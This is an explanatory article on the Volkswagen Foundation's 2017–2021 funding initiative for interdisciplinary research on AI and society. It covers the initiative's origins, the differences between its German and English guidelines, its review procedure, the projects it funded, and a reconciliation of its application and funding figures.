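# The Volkswagen Foundation's "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future": origins, rules and calls

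## How the initiative came about, 2016 to 2017

"Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future" was a funding programme of the Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder in Hanover, Germany. It funded research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society, but only projects in which engineers or computer scientists worked with social scientists or humanities scholars. The foundation's governing board approved the programme in November 2017, and the foundation has since closed it.

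### The foundation and its money

The Federal Republic of Germany and the state of Lower Saxony agreed to set up the Volkswagen Foundation (VolkswagenStiftung) in a 1961 treaty and endowed it with the proceeds from privatising the Volkswagen works. Despite its name, the foundation does not belong to the car maker. It began work in Hanover in 1962, according to its annual report *status 2024*. It started with the equivalent of just over €500 million and a claim on the profits from the Volkswagen shares that the two governments held. By 2018 its capital was about €3.2 billion, according to its annual report for that year, *Jahresbericht 2018*.

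The foundation is private in legal form, but governments choose every member of the Board of Trustees (Kuratorium), which directs and supervises it. The federal government names seven of the fourteen trustees and the government of Lower Saxony names the other seven, for at most two terms of five years. At the end of 2018 the chair was Gabriele Heinen-Kljajić, who had been Lower Saxony's science minister until the year before, and one of her two deputies was a state secretary in the federal research ministry. Jürgen Leohold, who ran Volkswagen AG's AutoUni until 2018, was also a trustee, but one seat in fourteen gives the company little influence over what the foundation funds. The two governments clearly have closer ties to the foundation than Volkswagen does.

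The foundation has two budgets. General funding (Allgemeine Förderung) comes largely from the return on the foundation's own capital, and researchers anywhere in Germany can compete for it. The Niedersächsisches Vorab goes to universities and research institutes in Lower Saxony. Its main source is the dividend the foundation receives on about 30 million Volkswagen shares owned by the state. The state's science ministry proposes how to use this money, and the trustees approve it. They released €17.5 million of it at one meeting in 2018, according to *Weitere 17,5 Millionen Euro bewilligt* (2018), from the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Kultur.

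In 2018 the Vorab, the foundation's funding for Lower Saxony, was larger than its general funding, at €133.1 million against €74.1 million. It also varied far more between 2015 and 2018, falling from €154.0 million to €38.6 million in a single year before rising again, while general funding stayed between €65.7 million and €84.9 million a year. The AI initiative drew on general funding, so the foundation's staff could design it themselves and take it to the board, and a poor year for Volkswagen's shareholders would not have left it without money.

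### Robotics and computational social science

The account of how the initiative began comes mainly from the two people who ran it, Franz Dettenwanger, who handled the engineering side, and Hanna Wielandt, who handled the social sciences. Gesa Jones interviewed them for the foundation's website in *We Need Interdisciplinary Cooperation on Equal Terms*, which the foundation's *Thematic Focus* page dates to 30 September 2019. They were recalling the start of their own programme two or three years later, in a publication of their employer. Other pages confirm the events they mention, but the account of what people said there relies on their memory.

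Dettenwanger traced one beginning of the initiative to the workshop "Robotics in the 21st Century: Challenges and Promises", held from 25 to 28 September 2016. The foundation funded it together with HeKKSaGOn, a network of German and Japanese universities. Florentin Wörgötter of the University of Göttingen chaired a committee of twelve, including members from Stanford, Osaka and Lausanne. On the workshop's website, Universität Göttingen's *Robotics in the 21st century* (2016), the organisers stressed the "heavily interdisciplinary character" of robotics and wanted to integrate its contributing sciences more closely.

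By Dettenwanger's account, several engineers at the meeting went further and asked for experts in ethics, law and the social sciences to investigate what AI systems do to society "before it is too late". He gave only the gist of these remarks and named no speaker, so his account does not show how many of those present shared this view. He said the foundation decided to act. If he remembered correctly, the request came from engineers, who might otherwise have seen such a programme as an attempt to put outsiders in charge of judging their work.

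Wielandt added a strand from the social sciences. The foundation already had a funding scheme for computational social science, the study of society using computational methods and the data people leave behind when they use digital media. The scheme grew out of two foundation conferences, on digital humanities in 2013 and on big data in 2015. According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *International Research in Computational Social Sciences (completed)* page, the money went to workshops, summer schools and international collaborations of up to four postdoctoral researchers. The scheme was under way by February 2016, when early-career researchers could attend a four-day meeting in Cologne to find partners for it. A mailing-list notice advertised the meeting as a *Networking Opportunity for International Research in Computational Social Sciences*.

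Every team in that scheme needed a social scientist, but teams did not have to mix disciplines. Computing supplied the tools for answering social science's questions. The AI initiative changed this arrangement. Wielandt said that its projects should bring technology and social questions together, and that cooperation "on equal terms" was a condition of funding. VolkswagenStiftung's *Information zur Antragstellung 114* (2019), the initiative's guidelines of that November, excluded projects that used AI merely as a new method for answering questions in social science, which would have ruled out much of what the older scheme had funded.

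### The Einbeck workshop

Before the board voted, the foundation wanted to find out whether enough researchers were interested and whether the cooperation it had in mind was realistic. Dettenwanger said such cooperation was easy to formulate but hard to put into practice. In October 2017 the foundation therefore held a workshop, "Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Tomorrow's World", in Einbeck, Lower Saxony, for about 50 researchers it had selected from the technical sciences, the social sciences and the humanities.

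Sources differ on how long the workshop lasted. Dettenwanger recalled a "one-week workshop", but Trinity College Dublin's Centre for Digital Humanities, which sent its co-director Jennifer Edmond, gave the dates as 4 to 7 October in its notice *Dr Jennifer Edmond participates in the Volkswagen Foundation interdisciplinary workshop*. Four days is the safer figure, because the centre wrote its notice before the event and Dettenwanger spoke two years after it. He may have meant that the workshop filled most of a working week.

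The participants discussed current topics in AI, as well as the difficulties and benefits of working across disciplines and how to prepare such cooperation so that every discipline gains. From the start, the agenda included the danger that one discipline could easily end up with a lesser role in a mixed team, for example when a philosopher writes the ethics chapter for a project that engineers have already planned. Dettenwanger said that the workshop exposed "sometimes very different research cultures and languages" but also showed the promise of such teams. Afterwards, the foundation was convinced that the programme would be worthwhile for research in Germany.

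The Einbeck workshop was a weak test of demand, because the foundation had chosen the guests, and people who accept an invitation to talk about AI and society for four days are likely to welcome money for research on it. Dettenwanger said that the number of applications for planning grants in the first round surprised the foundation, so it had evidently not learned from the workshop how large the demand was. The workshop was more useful as a test of feasibility, because the foundation could watch researchers from different fields trying to talk to each other.

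One result of Einbeck, according to Wielandt, was that teams should have a "discovery phase" (in German *Findungsphase*), so the foundation created the planning grant, worth up to €150,000 over nine to twelve months. An ordinary research grant pays for work on a question that the applicants have already settled, which suits colleagues who share a field. A computer scientist and a lawyer who have never worked together must first find each other, notice that they use a word such as "bias" in different senses, and agree on a question that both consider worth several years of their time. Few funders pay for this stage. Applicants for the planning grant still needed a rough idea to convince the reviewers.

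In its annual report for 2018, the VolkswagenStiftung gave a more general argument for the planning phase. It argued that researchers develop interdisciplinarity by working together and cannot simply declare it in an application. They need a common language before they have a common basis for work, the foundation said, and the short cycles of German research funding leave almost no time to develop one. The foundation had not offered planning grants before. By 2019, Wielandt said, it had built similar preparatory phases into other programmes, including "Change of Course", which brings life scientists together with natural scientists and engineers.

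The board had approved the initiative by the end of November, less than eight weeks after the Einbeck workshop ended. The basic plan must have existed before the workshop. Dettenwanger's account fits this, since he presented the workshop as a check on an initiative that was already heading for the board. The directors traced only the discovery phase to the workshop itself.

### The board's decision, the dates and the titles

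Dettenwanger said the decision of November 2017 made the foundation one of the first German funders to offer this kind of support, though this is the foundation's own assessment. The initiative was also part of a wider overhaul. The foundation's press release *Mehr Fördermittel und neue Initiativen* (July 2018) lists it among five new programmes of 2017. The others supported newly appointed professors, small academic subjects, research on Europe's future and research on global challenges.

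The AI initiative did not entirely fit this overhaul, because it prescribed a topic. The foundation was moving away from such programmes and towards ones that change how researchers work, because it thought that competition for short-term grants left too little room for exploration. But in the AI initiative it gave at least as much weight to the form of the cooperation as to the topic, and its magazine, VolkswagenStiftung's *Impulse 2018* (2018), describes new kinds of project team as a precondition for funding.

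The foundation's publications give two different years for the start of the initiative. Its page *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future (completed)* dates the launch to November 2017, the month of the board's decision, but a table in its annual report for 2018 has "since 2018". The table seems to count from the first deadline, which for the AI initiative was 5 July 2018. It also gives 2018 for the programme for small subjects, which, according to the same report, was set up in 2017 and had its first deadline in 2018.

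The board established the initiative in November 2017, and the first applicants competed in 2018. The foundation dated the first call to 2017 in the press release but to 2018 in the annual report. Perhaps it announced the programme soon after the board's vote and opened it for applications some months later. The table shows 43 awards in 2018 but 44 in total, so the foundation had apparently made one small award under this heading before 2018.

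The programme's English title also changed, while the German title stayed the same. The German title, "Künstliche Intelligenz – Ihre Auswirkungen auf die Gesellschaft von morgen", means "Artificial intelligence: its effects on the society of tomorrow". In its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Volkswagen Foundation used a close translation, "Artificial Intelligence - Its Impact on the Society of Tomorrow". By September 2019 it was using "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future" in English. The exact German equivalent of this phrase had already appeared in the annual report for 2018 and in the VolkswagenStiftung's guidelines of 2019, as the heading under which projects were to find their questions.

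The later English title suits the programme better. The word "impact" in the earlier one suggests that technology is finished before it affects society, which would leave social scientists to measure the harm. In its guidelines, the foundation said it wanted findings that would help shape both society and the technology.

### The reasons the foundation gave

In the guidelines, the foundation also explained why AI deserved its own programme. It expected AI to transform society fundamentally. It argued that, unlike the great technological upheavals of the past, this one was reaching nearly every area and stratum of society at once, and at an increasing pace.

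The Volkswagen Foundation gave more concrete examples in its launch announcement. It began with self-driving cars, autonomous robots and self-learning programs whose behaviour even their designers no longer fully understand. It then gave an example of a threat from image recognition, an algorithm that infers a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, using the proportions and expression of the face among other things. The foundation asked what would happen in countries that prohibit homosexuality if a single photograph were enough. Its example of a benefit came from medicine, where image recognition can determine the properties of the tissue around a tumour and so improve the diagnosis.

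The foundation wrote that the face-reading algorithm worked "with great accuracy" but cited no study for this. The worry does not depend on the algorithm's accuracy, because a government that trusted an inaccurate one would still persecute people, including some outside the group it was looking for. For a lawyer or a political scientist, accuracy is only part of the problem, since the harm also depends on what the law forbids and who has access to the photographs, which an engineer cannot settle by improving the program.

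The tumour example is much less alarming, but it comes from the same branch of AI. The foundation saw new questions of responsibility and a possible need for new laws in both kinds of application, and evidently did not regard dangerous systems as a separate class to be studied apart from useful ones. It concluded that engineers and social scientists must take part in development "right from the start". However, the foundation can fund only research institutions, so it could bring social scientists in at the start of a university project but had no similar influence over a company's product.

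## What applicants had to do and how they were judged

The foundation published its guidelines for applicants in German and English. The November 2019 versions differ in several places, and some of the differences would have mattered to an applicant who read only one version.

### Mixed teams and excluded projects

The Volkswagen Foundation's German guidelines, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), required technical expertise together with expertise from the social sciences, the humanities or both. Its English guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future* (2019), asked for "expertise in engineering, social sciences and / or humanities". A team of sociologists and historians with no engineer could claim to meet the English condition, because "and / or" can apply to the whole list. The German wording, "sowohl ... als auch" ("both ... and"), rules out this reading.

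The Volkswagen Foundation had already used the looser wording when it announced the programme's launch. The wording also appears in EPFL's *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future*, a notice about the 2018 call for researchers at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. It probably misled few people, since the foundation also wrote in the English guidelines that it wanted joint research by the social and engineering sciences. A team without engineers would have had a weak application even if the eligibility rule allowed it.

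The foundation addressed the programme mainly to social scientists and engineers, and the place of the humanities was less clear. According to EPFL's notice, humanities scholars were "welcome" in 2018, but in the guidelines of November 2019 the foundation called their participation only "possible". Under the German rule, a philosopher or historian could still supply the non-technical expertise, so a team without a social scientist was eligible.

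Besides requiring both kinds of researcher on the team, the foundation wanted them to exchange knowledge "at eye level", a literal translation of the German idiom *auf Augenhöhe* ("on equal terms"). This meant that the partners should work out the topic and research questions together, and that each should gain new skills. Reviewers could only infer from an application whether a team would work like this. One clue would have been the budget table, in which each group had to show its costs separately, because a sociologist with a tenth of the money is unlikely to be an equal partner.

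The foundation also excluded both the development of AI systems without regard to their effects on society and social research that used AI only as a tool, however well mixed the team was.

Suppose three computer scientists and a sociologist want to build a program that recognises pedestrians more reliably in fog, with the sociologist recruiting drivers for the tests. The team has the right mix of disciplines, but the project would fail because the team asks only how well the program works. It might have had a chance if the partners had asked who should answer for an accident when a driver has learned to rely on the program, and how the program should therefore hand control back to the driver.

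Suppose political scientists and computer scientists train a program to sort forty years of parliamentary speeches by their tone towards immigrants. This project would fail too, even though both disciplines have real work to do and the results could be valuable, because its subject is parliament and AI is only a faster way of reading the speeches. The same people could instead have proposed studying what happens to parliamentary debate when politicians let programs draft their speeches.

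In German, the foundation declared projects that used AI only as a research tool "excluded" and called the mere development of AI "not sufficient" for a successful application. In English, it swapped the two descriptions. Either kind of project would have failed under both versions, so this looks like loose translation rather than two different policies.

### The terms of the two grants

| | Planning grant | Full grant |
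|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum | €150,000 | €1.5 million |
| Length | Nine to twelve months | Up to four years |
| Working groups | No limit stated | Up to five |
| First document | Application of up to three pages | Pre-proposal of up to five pages |
| Selection | One stage, on the written application | Two stages, with a full proposal and a presentation |
| Time to decision | About six months | About ten months |

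A full grant of €1.5 million was large for one team, but five groups sharing it equally over four years would each have had €75,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher.

The limit of five groups per project was apparently not strict. According to the VolkswagenStiftung's annual report for 2018, 31 research groups took part in the first six projects, one more than the limit allowed. Either the foundation let at least one project exceed the limit, or it counted groups differently in the report. In the Volkswagen Foundation's *AI & Society*, an interview with staff after the initiative had ended, the project manager Miriam Reinhart said that during the coronavirus pandemic teams could also extend their projects, move money between budget items or add new topics.

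Anyone with a doctorate could apply, from recent postdoctoral researchers to professors. The foundation added in its English guidelines that applicants had to work at a university or research institute. Companies and campaign groups could not receive a share of the grant.

An institution in Germany had to lead, but researchers abroad could take part, and the foundation would also pay their direct project costs. In English, the foundation applied this rule to "the full proposal", which might have led a foreign researcher to think that the lead applicant for a planning grant could be based elsewhere. The German term, *Hauptantragstellung*, means "lead application" and makes no such distinction. In line with the German rule, EPFL told its researchers that the German institution had to submit the application, without distinguishing between the grants.

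The foundation paid all the direct costs of a project. According to EPFL, these included the lead researcher's salary if the post was not permanent. The foundation did not pay overheads, which are a project's share of general university costs such as administration and heating. A university that won a full grant had to cover these from other funds.

A planning grant lasted a year at most and a doctorate takes several, so the foundation allowed doctoral posts only if applicants could guarantee money for the whole doctorate. In German, it called this an exception and required applicants to confirm the guarantee in the application. For most teams, this would have meant hiring postdoctoral researchers for the planning year or spending the money on meetings and existing staff's time.

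The two versions also differ on applications to other funders. Under the English version, the foundation refused to process an application that the team had "already" submitted elsewhere in the same or a similar form. Under the German version, it refused only applications that another funder was considering at the same time. A team that another funder had just rejected could therefore apply under the German rule but not under the English one. EPFL gave its researchers the stricter version, and some of them may have held back a proposal that the foundation would have accepted.

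Besides the two grants, the foundation was open to proposals for symposia, public debates, publications and science communication on AI and society. Researchers had to consult the foundation first and could apply only if invited.

### An optional planning year

The €150,000 planning grant and the €1.5 million full grant were separate offers, not two stages of one competition. Wielandt told Jones that the planning grant was optional, that everyone could compete for a full grant, and that having held a planning grant gave a team no formal advantage. She may have added to confusion about this by mentioning, in the same interview, planning teams that were "not successful in the second stage". In the guidelines, the foundation used "two-stage" only for the way it selected full grants.

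A planning grant could still help a team informally. One of its purposes was to let teams prepare an application for a full grant, and a team that had spent a year working out its question with the foundation's money would probably write a better pre-proposal. Researchers who already knew each other and had a question could save time by applying for a full grant directly.

This saved considerable time. A team that applied for a planning grant, used the shortest planning phase of nine months and then applied for a full grant would have waited at least 25 months for the final decision before starting its main research.

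### From application to decision

Applicants had to write their applications in English, with a summary in German as well, and submit them through the foundation's online portal by 2 p.m. on the day of the deadline. For a planning grant, applicants had to describe their project in up to three pages, not counting the bibliography and a one-page CV for each leading researcher. They also had to name the people and institutions involved and explain how they would use the planning phase.

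The foundation's staff first checked whether each application complied with the guidelines. The review panel then briefly assessed each one. There was no interview, and teams could expect a decision about six months after applying.

To apply for a full grant, a team first had to submit a pre-proposal of up to five pages that addressed the selection criteria, along with CVs of up to two pages, a one-page work plan and a budget table for each group. After a formal check by the staff, the panel compared the pre-proposals on scientific quality and fit with the call. Wielandt called these comparisons "quick assessments". The foundation then invited the most promising teams to write a full proposal and present it to the panel in Hanover, where the reviewers could discuss it with them. It expected each of the two stages to take about five months.

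The procedure was originally shorter. In 2018 both grants had the same July deadline, and EPFL told its researchers to expect interviews for full grants in mid-October. The foundation seems to have first planned much the same for 2019, judging by a copy of the call, *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future*, on Fundit, a French website that lists research funding. Teams were to send a synopsis of at most five pages with their application, the best teams would present their projects in mid-October, and the foundation would decide in early December. The copy does not mention a separate full proposal by invitation.

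The foundation changed this plan during 2019. In a second notice with the same title, EPFL's *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future*, the deadline for planning grants is still 4 July 2019, but the deadline for full grants is 17 October. By the end of September, Wielandt was describing a procedure in which the panel chose which teams to invite to write full proposals. The foundation had therefore made the change before it published the full details in its guidelines of November 2019.

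The new procedure took about twice as long, but it gave reviewers more to read before they recommended spending up to €1.5 million, and only teams with a realistic chance had to write a long proposal. The later deadline also helped first-round teams with planning grants. They would otherwise have had to apply for a full grant in July 2019, perhaps only half a year into their planning.

### The review panel and its criteria

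The panel had eight to ten members from several disciplines and countries. Dettenwanger told Jones that the foundation chose members who together covered all the participating disciplines, so the membership changed somewhat each time. He considered it crucial that they discussed the proposals together from their different perspectives. Because the panel was so small and subjects could range from robotics to criminal law, reviewers must often have judged work outside their own fields. This has an advantage in a programme of this kind, because a proposal that only a computer scientist can follow is unlikely to come from an equal partnership. But it also means that the verdict on a project's technical or legal details could depend on one or two people.

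Wielandt said that the foundation competed with other institutions for reviewers and that the AI boom made the search harder.

In the English guidelines, the Volkswagen Foundation listed five criteria:

- the relevance of the topic, with its innovative content, quality and originality
- the need for interdisciplinary cooperation and its added value
- the potential for new methods
- the expected advance on existing knowledge
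- the composition of the team

The German list has only four criteria, because it leaves out the advance on existing knowledge. The omission probably had little effect, since reviewers can hardly judge a project's originality without asking what it would add to existing knowledge. The German list also adds the researchers' scientific qualifications to the criterion on the team, though in English the foundation mentioned these elsewhere as something the panel would review. The foundation gave no weights for the criteria in either language.

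The most distinctive criterion was the need for cooperation. Applicants had to show that their question required several disciplines, which is harder than showing that several disciplines would find it interesting. The invented project on fog would have fared badly here, because the computer scientists could have done it without the sociologist.

Wielandt said that reviewers also considered how a team planned to communicate its results to the public, which is on neither list, and that the foundation liked proposals to address this from the beginning. The guidelines mention science communication only as something for which applicants could request extra money, so someone who had not read the interview could easily have treated it as optional. Wielandt also called international collaboration "very important", although the guidelines describe it only as welcome.

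Wielandt said that the foundation was also "explicitly looking for high-risk projects" and would accept applications whose outcome was still unclear, if they could open up realistic scenarios of the future. None of the written criteria mentions risk, however, and a panel may not favour risky ideas even when the funder does. A proposal that one reviewer finds brilliant and the others implausible can easily lose to one that everybody considers sound.

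The foundation was already using ways to counter this elsewhere. According to the VolkswagenStiftung's annual report for 2018, each panel member in its two small-grant programmes could recommend one application per meeting against the votes of the others. In one of them, "Experiment!", the foundation also drew some of the winners by lot from applications that had passed a quality check. It described neither method in the guidelines for the AI initiative. Caution is understandable with a grant of €1.5 million, but the foundation could have tried either method with the planning grants, which were worth little more than the €120,000 that "Experiment!" offered.

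In the German guidelines, the Volkswagen Foundation told applicants for planning grants that it could not usually explain its decisions in detail or pass on detailed comments from the reviewers, because it received many applications and asked the panel for only a brief assessment of each. In the English version, it gave only the first reason and referred to unsuccessful "pre-proposals", although the sentence is in the paragraph on planning grants, which did not involve any. In the earlier text that Fundit copied, almost the same sentence follows the description of full grants, where it makes sense. The foundation seems to have moved the sentence when it revised the guidelines, without adapting it.

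Applicants did not receive detailed comments. Writing them would have been a great deal of work for eight to ten reviewers, since there were more than 120 applications for planning grants in the first round alone. But the lack of comments was a particular disadvantage for people who had never worked together before. If an application from a computer scientist and a lawyer failed, for example, they could not tell whether the panel disliked their idea or thought one of them had too small a part in it, which they would have needed to know before trying again.

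## The three rounds of awards, 2018 to 2021

Researchers applied to the initiative in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the foundation announced the last winners in late 2021. The foundation says it awarded 21 full grants and 48 planning grants in all.

| | First round | Second round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for planning grants | 5 July 2018 | 4 July 2019 | 7 July 2020 |
| Deadline for full grants | 5 July 2018 | 17 October 2019 | 15 October 2020 |
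| Applications for planning grants | 126 | 75 | – |
| Planning grants awarded | 19 | 17 | Up to 12 |
| Applications for full grants | 44 | 83 | – |
| Full grants awarded | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Money for full grants | Up to €8.8 million | Up to €10.2 million | €9.8 million |

The entries marked "up to" are the foundation's totals minus the known awards. When the foundation announced the last seven projects, it did not say how many teams had applied.

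EPFL's calendar entry for the Volkswagen Foundation's 2020 call lists the deadlines for the last round. TRDF's *Volkswagen Foundation*, a notice for researchers at the Technion in Israel, gives the same October date for full grants. Ulrike Bischler, a funding officer, later placed the last deadline "at the end of 2020" in the foundation's interview with its staff, which was roughly right.

### Applications and success rates

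Between the first and second rounds, applications for planning grants fell from 126 to 75, while applications for full grants rose from 44 to 83. Some of the 19 first planning teams probably applied for full grants, but even if all of them did, they would account for less than half of the increase. The new two-stage procedure may have attracted more teams.

The success rate for planning grants rose from 15 to 23 per cent, while the rate for full grants fell from 14 to about 10 per cent. Across its general funding, the foundation approved about 22 per cent of applications in 2018 and 21 per cent in 2019, so a full grant was harder to win than its average award. However, the 10 per cent is a share of all teams that sent a pre-proposal, and most of the unsuccessful teams may have written only that five-page document.

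### The first round

The Volkswagen Foundation reported six full grants in the first round, but its *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative* names only five, which together received about €7 million.

A team from Kaiserslautern, Hamburg, Friedrichshafen and Birmingham received about €1.5 million to study algorithms in criminal justice, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers wanted to compare decisions made by people alone, by programs alone and by people with a program's help. Supporters argue that these programs avoid human prejudice. Testing that argument requires knowing how well judges decide without the program and whether they follow its advice. Apparently the same team later presented its findings in a comic essay, "AI in court", about a young American convicted on the basis of an AI-supported system. Miriam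 Reinhart, the project manager, mentioned it as a project that had particularly impressed her.

Leibniz University Hannover received about €1.4 million for work on bias in automated decisions, such as those about job applicants and loans. Philosophers were to analyse the concepts, lawyers to examine how the law uses them, and computer scientists to develop technical solutions. The project could easily meet the criterion that its question must require several disciplines. A programmer removing discrimination from a program has to decide what counts as discrimination, and a definition that satisfies a philosopher may still conflict with the law.

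The universities of Duisburg-Essen, Bielefeld and Kassel and the Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg received about €1.5 million to study what happens to people who regularly talk to machines. They planned to observe children using talking devices, adults using a health app that gives advice in conversation, and older people in homes with built-in assistance. One question was whether people who never have to be polite to a machine become ruder to each other.

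The project ReThiCare, on robots for the care of older people, received about €1.2 million. Designers and engineers in Weimar, Chemnitz and Denmark wanted to rethink what such robots should look like and do. According to Bischler, the researchers first observed and worked alongside staff in care facilities. She found small solutions most convincing, such as a coloured, flashing cup that reminds people to drink.

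The German Cancer Research Center and three partners in Heidelberg and Berlin received about €1.4 million for a project on prostate cancer. They wanted to use machine learning to guide treatment decisions in a model region with 8 per cent of Germany's population, so that patients in rural areas would benefit as much as those in cities. Of the five projects, this one seems closest to the pure AI development that the guidelines excluded, but its questions about fair access and the right to health presumably made it eligible.

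The sixth project may have been the "Social Media Companion", a program that helps young people recognise fake news and AI-generated content. Bischler named it as one of the initiative's projects, and the foundation calls the team behind it COURAGE. It is not among the five projects in the press release or the seven of the last round, so if it had a full grant, it was either the sixth project or one of the eight in the second round.

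### The second round

The Volkswagen Foundation's trustees were due to decide on the second round of full grants in June 2020, according to its *Jahresbericht 2019*. They chose eight projects, according to India Education Diary's *University of Mannheim*, a reprint of a press release by one of the winning universities. That number is consistent with the final total of 21 full grants, of which six were awarded in the first round and seven in the last.

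The Mannheim project, "Consequences of AI for Urban Societies" (CAIUS), received €1.5 million over four years to study whether smart cities increase social inequality. It used traffic planning in the Rhine-Neckar region, around Mannheim, as its example. A program that plans bus routes from smartphone data could overlook people without smartphones, who may need buses the most. About €1 million of the grant went to the University of Mannheim. The computer scientist Heiner Stuckenschmidt and the sociologist Frauke Kreuter, who both held chairs there when they won the grant, led the project together.

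While the foundation was still judging the second round, it held the first meeting of the researchers it had already funded. More than 100 of them met at Herrenhausen Palace in Hanover on 7 and 8 November 2019, along with outside groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions. According to the annual report, the funded teams were by then working on subjects including health, mobility, the future of work and smart homes.

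### The last round

In the last round, the Volkswagen Foundation announced seven projects with total funding of €9.8 million. It wrote that each would receive around €1.5 million, but that total gives an average of €1.4 million.

Two of them concerned public communication. A team led by Neil Thurman of the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich received about €1.41 million over three years to study AI in local newsrooms, which are short of money and could use AI to research, write and distribute articles. The team wanted tools that save money and also respect journalists' professional values. It included researchers in law, journalism and computational linguistics from Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. A project in Hamburg aimed to develop a method to help regulators reason about the algorithms involved in public communication.

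AnonymPrevent, in Berlin and Magdeburg, had the most sensitive subject of the projects. It used AI to make remote assessment and treatment more anonymous for people with paedophilic tendencies, with the aim of preventing child abuse. Better anonymity could bring more of these people to a therapist, since those who fear exposure may never ask for treatment. Bischler said experts had praised the foundation's courage in taking on such subjects.

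The other four projects were:

- "AI Forensics", on making AI systems that process images easier to interpret, so that someone can be held accountable for them (Durham, Karlsruhe, Kassel and Santa Barbara)
- "From Machine Learning to Machine Teaching", on making both machines and people smarter (Frankfurt and Darmstadt)
- "The Answering Machine" (Dresden, Stuttgart, Tübingen and Zurich)
- "How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?" (Bonn, Karlsruhe and Vienna)

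Three of these seven teams had partners only in Germany, as did three of the five named winners in the first round. A team evidently did not need a foreign partner to win, although Wielandt emphasized international collaboration.

### From a planning grant to a full grant

The Bonn project on AI in science won both grants. The team applied for planning money in the second round and received it in December 2019, according to the University of Bonn's *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*. It wanted the money to find international partners and work out its methods. The idea was still very broad. The researchers proposed to study the use of AI, chiefly neural networks, in many disciplines across Europe, and to look for cultural and national differences.

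By 8 December 2021, when the University of Bonn published *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*, the team had €1.4 million for four years and a much narrower plan. It would examine research projects in film studies, sociology and the geosciences. Anna Echterhölter in Vienna would study how sociologists collected and classified data in the past. Jens Schröter in Bonn would trace the history of the AI techniques used in these fields, and Andreas Sudmann would observe how researchers work with them. Alexander Waibel in Karlsruhe would build an AI system that analyses and summarises scientific texts and lectures about the use of AI.

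The four leading researchers were the same in 2019 and 2021, so the planning grant did not bring them together. It probably helped them narrow a large question to one they could answer in four years. National differences, which had been part of the first plan, do not appear in the 2021 announcement.

The foundation's rule against using AI merely as a research tool did not exclude the Bonn project, because the team was studying how sociology changes when sociologists use AI. Waibel's system might not have qualified if he had proposed it alone.

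About 29 months passed between the planning grant deadline in July 2019 and the university's announcement of the full grant. Even so, a twelve-month planning phase could hardly have ended before the pre-proposal was due on 15 October 2020.

Another team that received a planning grant in the same round does not seem to have won a full grant. "Skills, Artificial Intelligence and Labour" (SKAIL) received €122,000 for nine months, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *SKAIL project on AI and society receives planning grant* (2020). Martin Krzywdzinski of the Berlin Social Science Center led the project, with partners in Berlin, London and Copenhagen. The team wanted to find out how workplace AI affects workers' chances of improving their skills. SKAIL is not among the seven full grants of the last round, the only one the team could have entered after its planning phase began.

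Genia Kostka and Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla received a first-round planning grant, which Freie Universität Berlin's *VW Funding* dates to 2019–2020. They wanted to compare state-business relations in AI across Germany and the European Union, the United States and China. Their project is not among the last seven either.

At least 21 of the 36 planning grants awarded in the first two rounds did not lead to a full grant within the initiative, because the foundation awarded only 15 full grants in the second and last rounds combined. Besides the Bonn team, the Mannheim team probably went from a planning grant to a full grant, since the University of Mannheim's *1.5 Mio Funding from VW Foundation for work on social impact* mentions earlier seed funding from the foundation.

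Teams that applied for planning grants in July 2020 were in a worse position, because they could expect a decision only around January 2021, three months after the last deadline for full grants. They could still use the money to start working together, but the initiative no longer offered a full grant to prepare for. When the foundation announced the last seven projects, it said it would update the initiative's content in 2022, so some of these teams may have hoped for another call.

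### Why the annual figures differ

For 2018, the VolkswagenStiftung reported 183 applications for a total of €59.4 million and 43 awards worth €8.8 million. For 2019, it reported 201 applications for €26.9 million and 36 awards worth €5.1 million. These figures do not match the award rounds, because the foundation counted by calendar year and apparently counted the two kinds of grant differently.

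The 201 applications in the 2019 figures are the 126 for planning grants in the first round plus the 75 in the second, and the 36 awards are the 19 and 17 made in those rounds. The success rate of 17.9 per cent that the foundation gave for 2019 is therefore an average over two rounds. The first planning grants probably appear in the 2019 figures because applicants who met the July 2018 deadline would have waited about six months for a decision.

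The 2018 figures seem to cover mainly full grants. The success rate of 13.6 per cent is six out of 44, and dividing €59.4 million by 44 gives an average request of €1.35 million, which is plausible for a full grant. The foundation appears to have counted each research group as a separate applicant in the total, because 44 teams of about four groups each would give roughly 183.

The 43 awards are harder to explain. The six winning projects had 31 groups, and the foundation wrote that the awards also included 12 planning grants, which makes 43. But elsewhere in the same annual report, it gave the number of planning grants as 19. Its figure of 36 for 2019 doesn't fit the possibility that it approved 12 in 2018 and the other seven early in 2019, which would have made that figure 24.

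The funding amounts also make the figure of 12 planning grants doubtful. The five named projects cost about €7 million of the €8.8 million, and 12 planning grants of the usual size would have left almost nothing for the sixth project. The figure of 19 is safer because it agrees with the next year's report.

This makes the number of planning grants in the last round uncertain. The final total of 48, less the 36 from the first two rounds, leaves 12. But the doubtful 12 from 2018 and the 36 from 2019 also add up to 48, so if the foundation reached its total by adding its annual figures, it may have awarded no planning grants in the last round. Some of the 48 may also have been workshops, since the foundation described them as "planning grants and workshops" in the interview with staff.

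### The total cost

The Volkswagen Foundation's guidelines of November 2019 set a maximum for each grant but no total budget for the initiative, so applicants could not tell from them how many projects the foundation would fund.

The Foundation had approved €13.9 million by the end of 2019 and €33.9 million by late 2021. Of the €20 million added in between, €9.8 million went to the last seven projects. The remaining €10.2 million had to cover the eight full grants of the second round and any planning grants in the last. If the last round had included 12 planning grants of the usual size, the eight projects would have received little more than €1 million each on average, although Mannheim alone received €1.5 million. This is another reason to suspect that there were fewer than 12.

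The final sum was €35.9 million, €2 million more than the total in late 2021, although the last deadline had passed in October 2020. Some of the increase may have paid for extensions, which the foundation allowed during the pandemic, or for extra work by existing teams.

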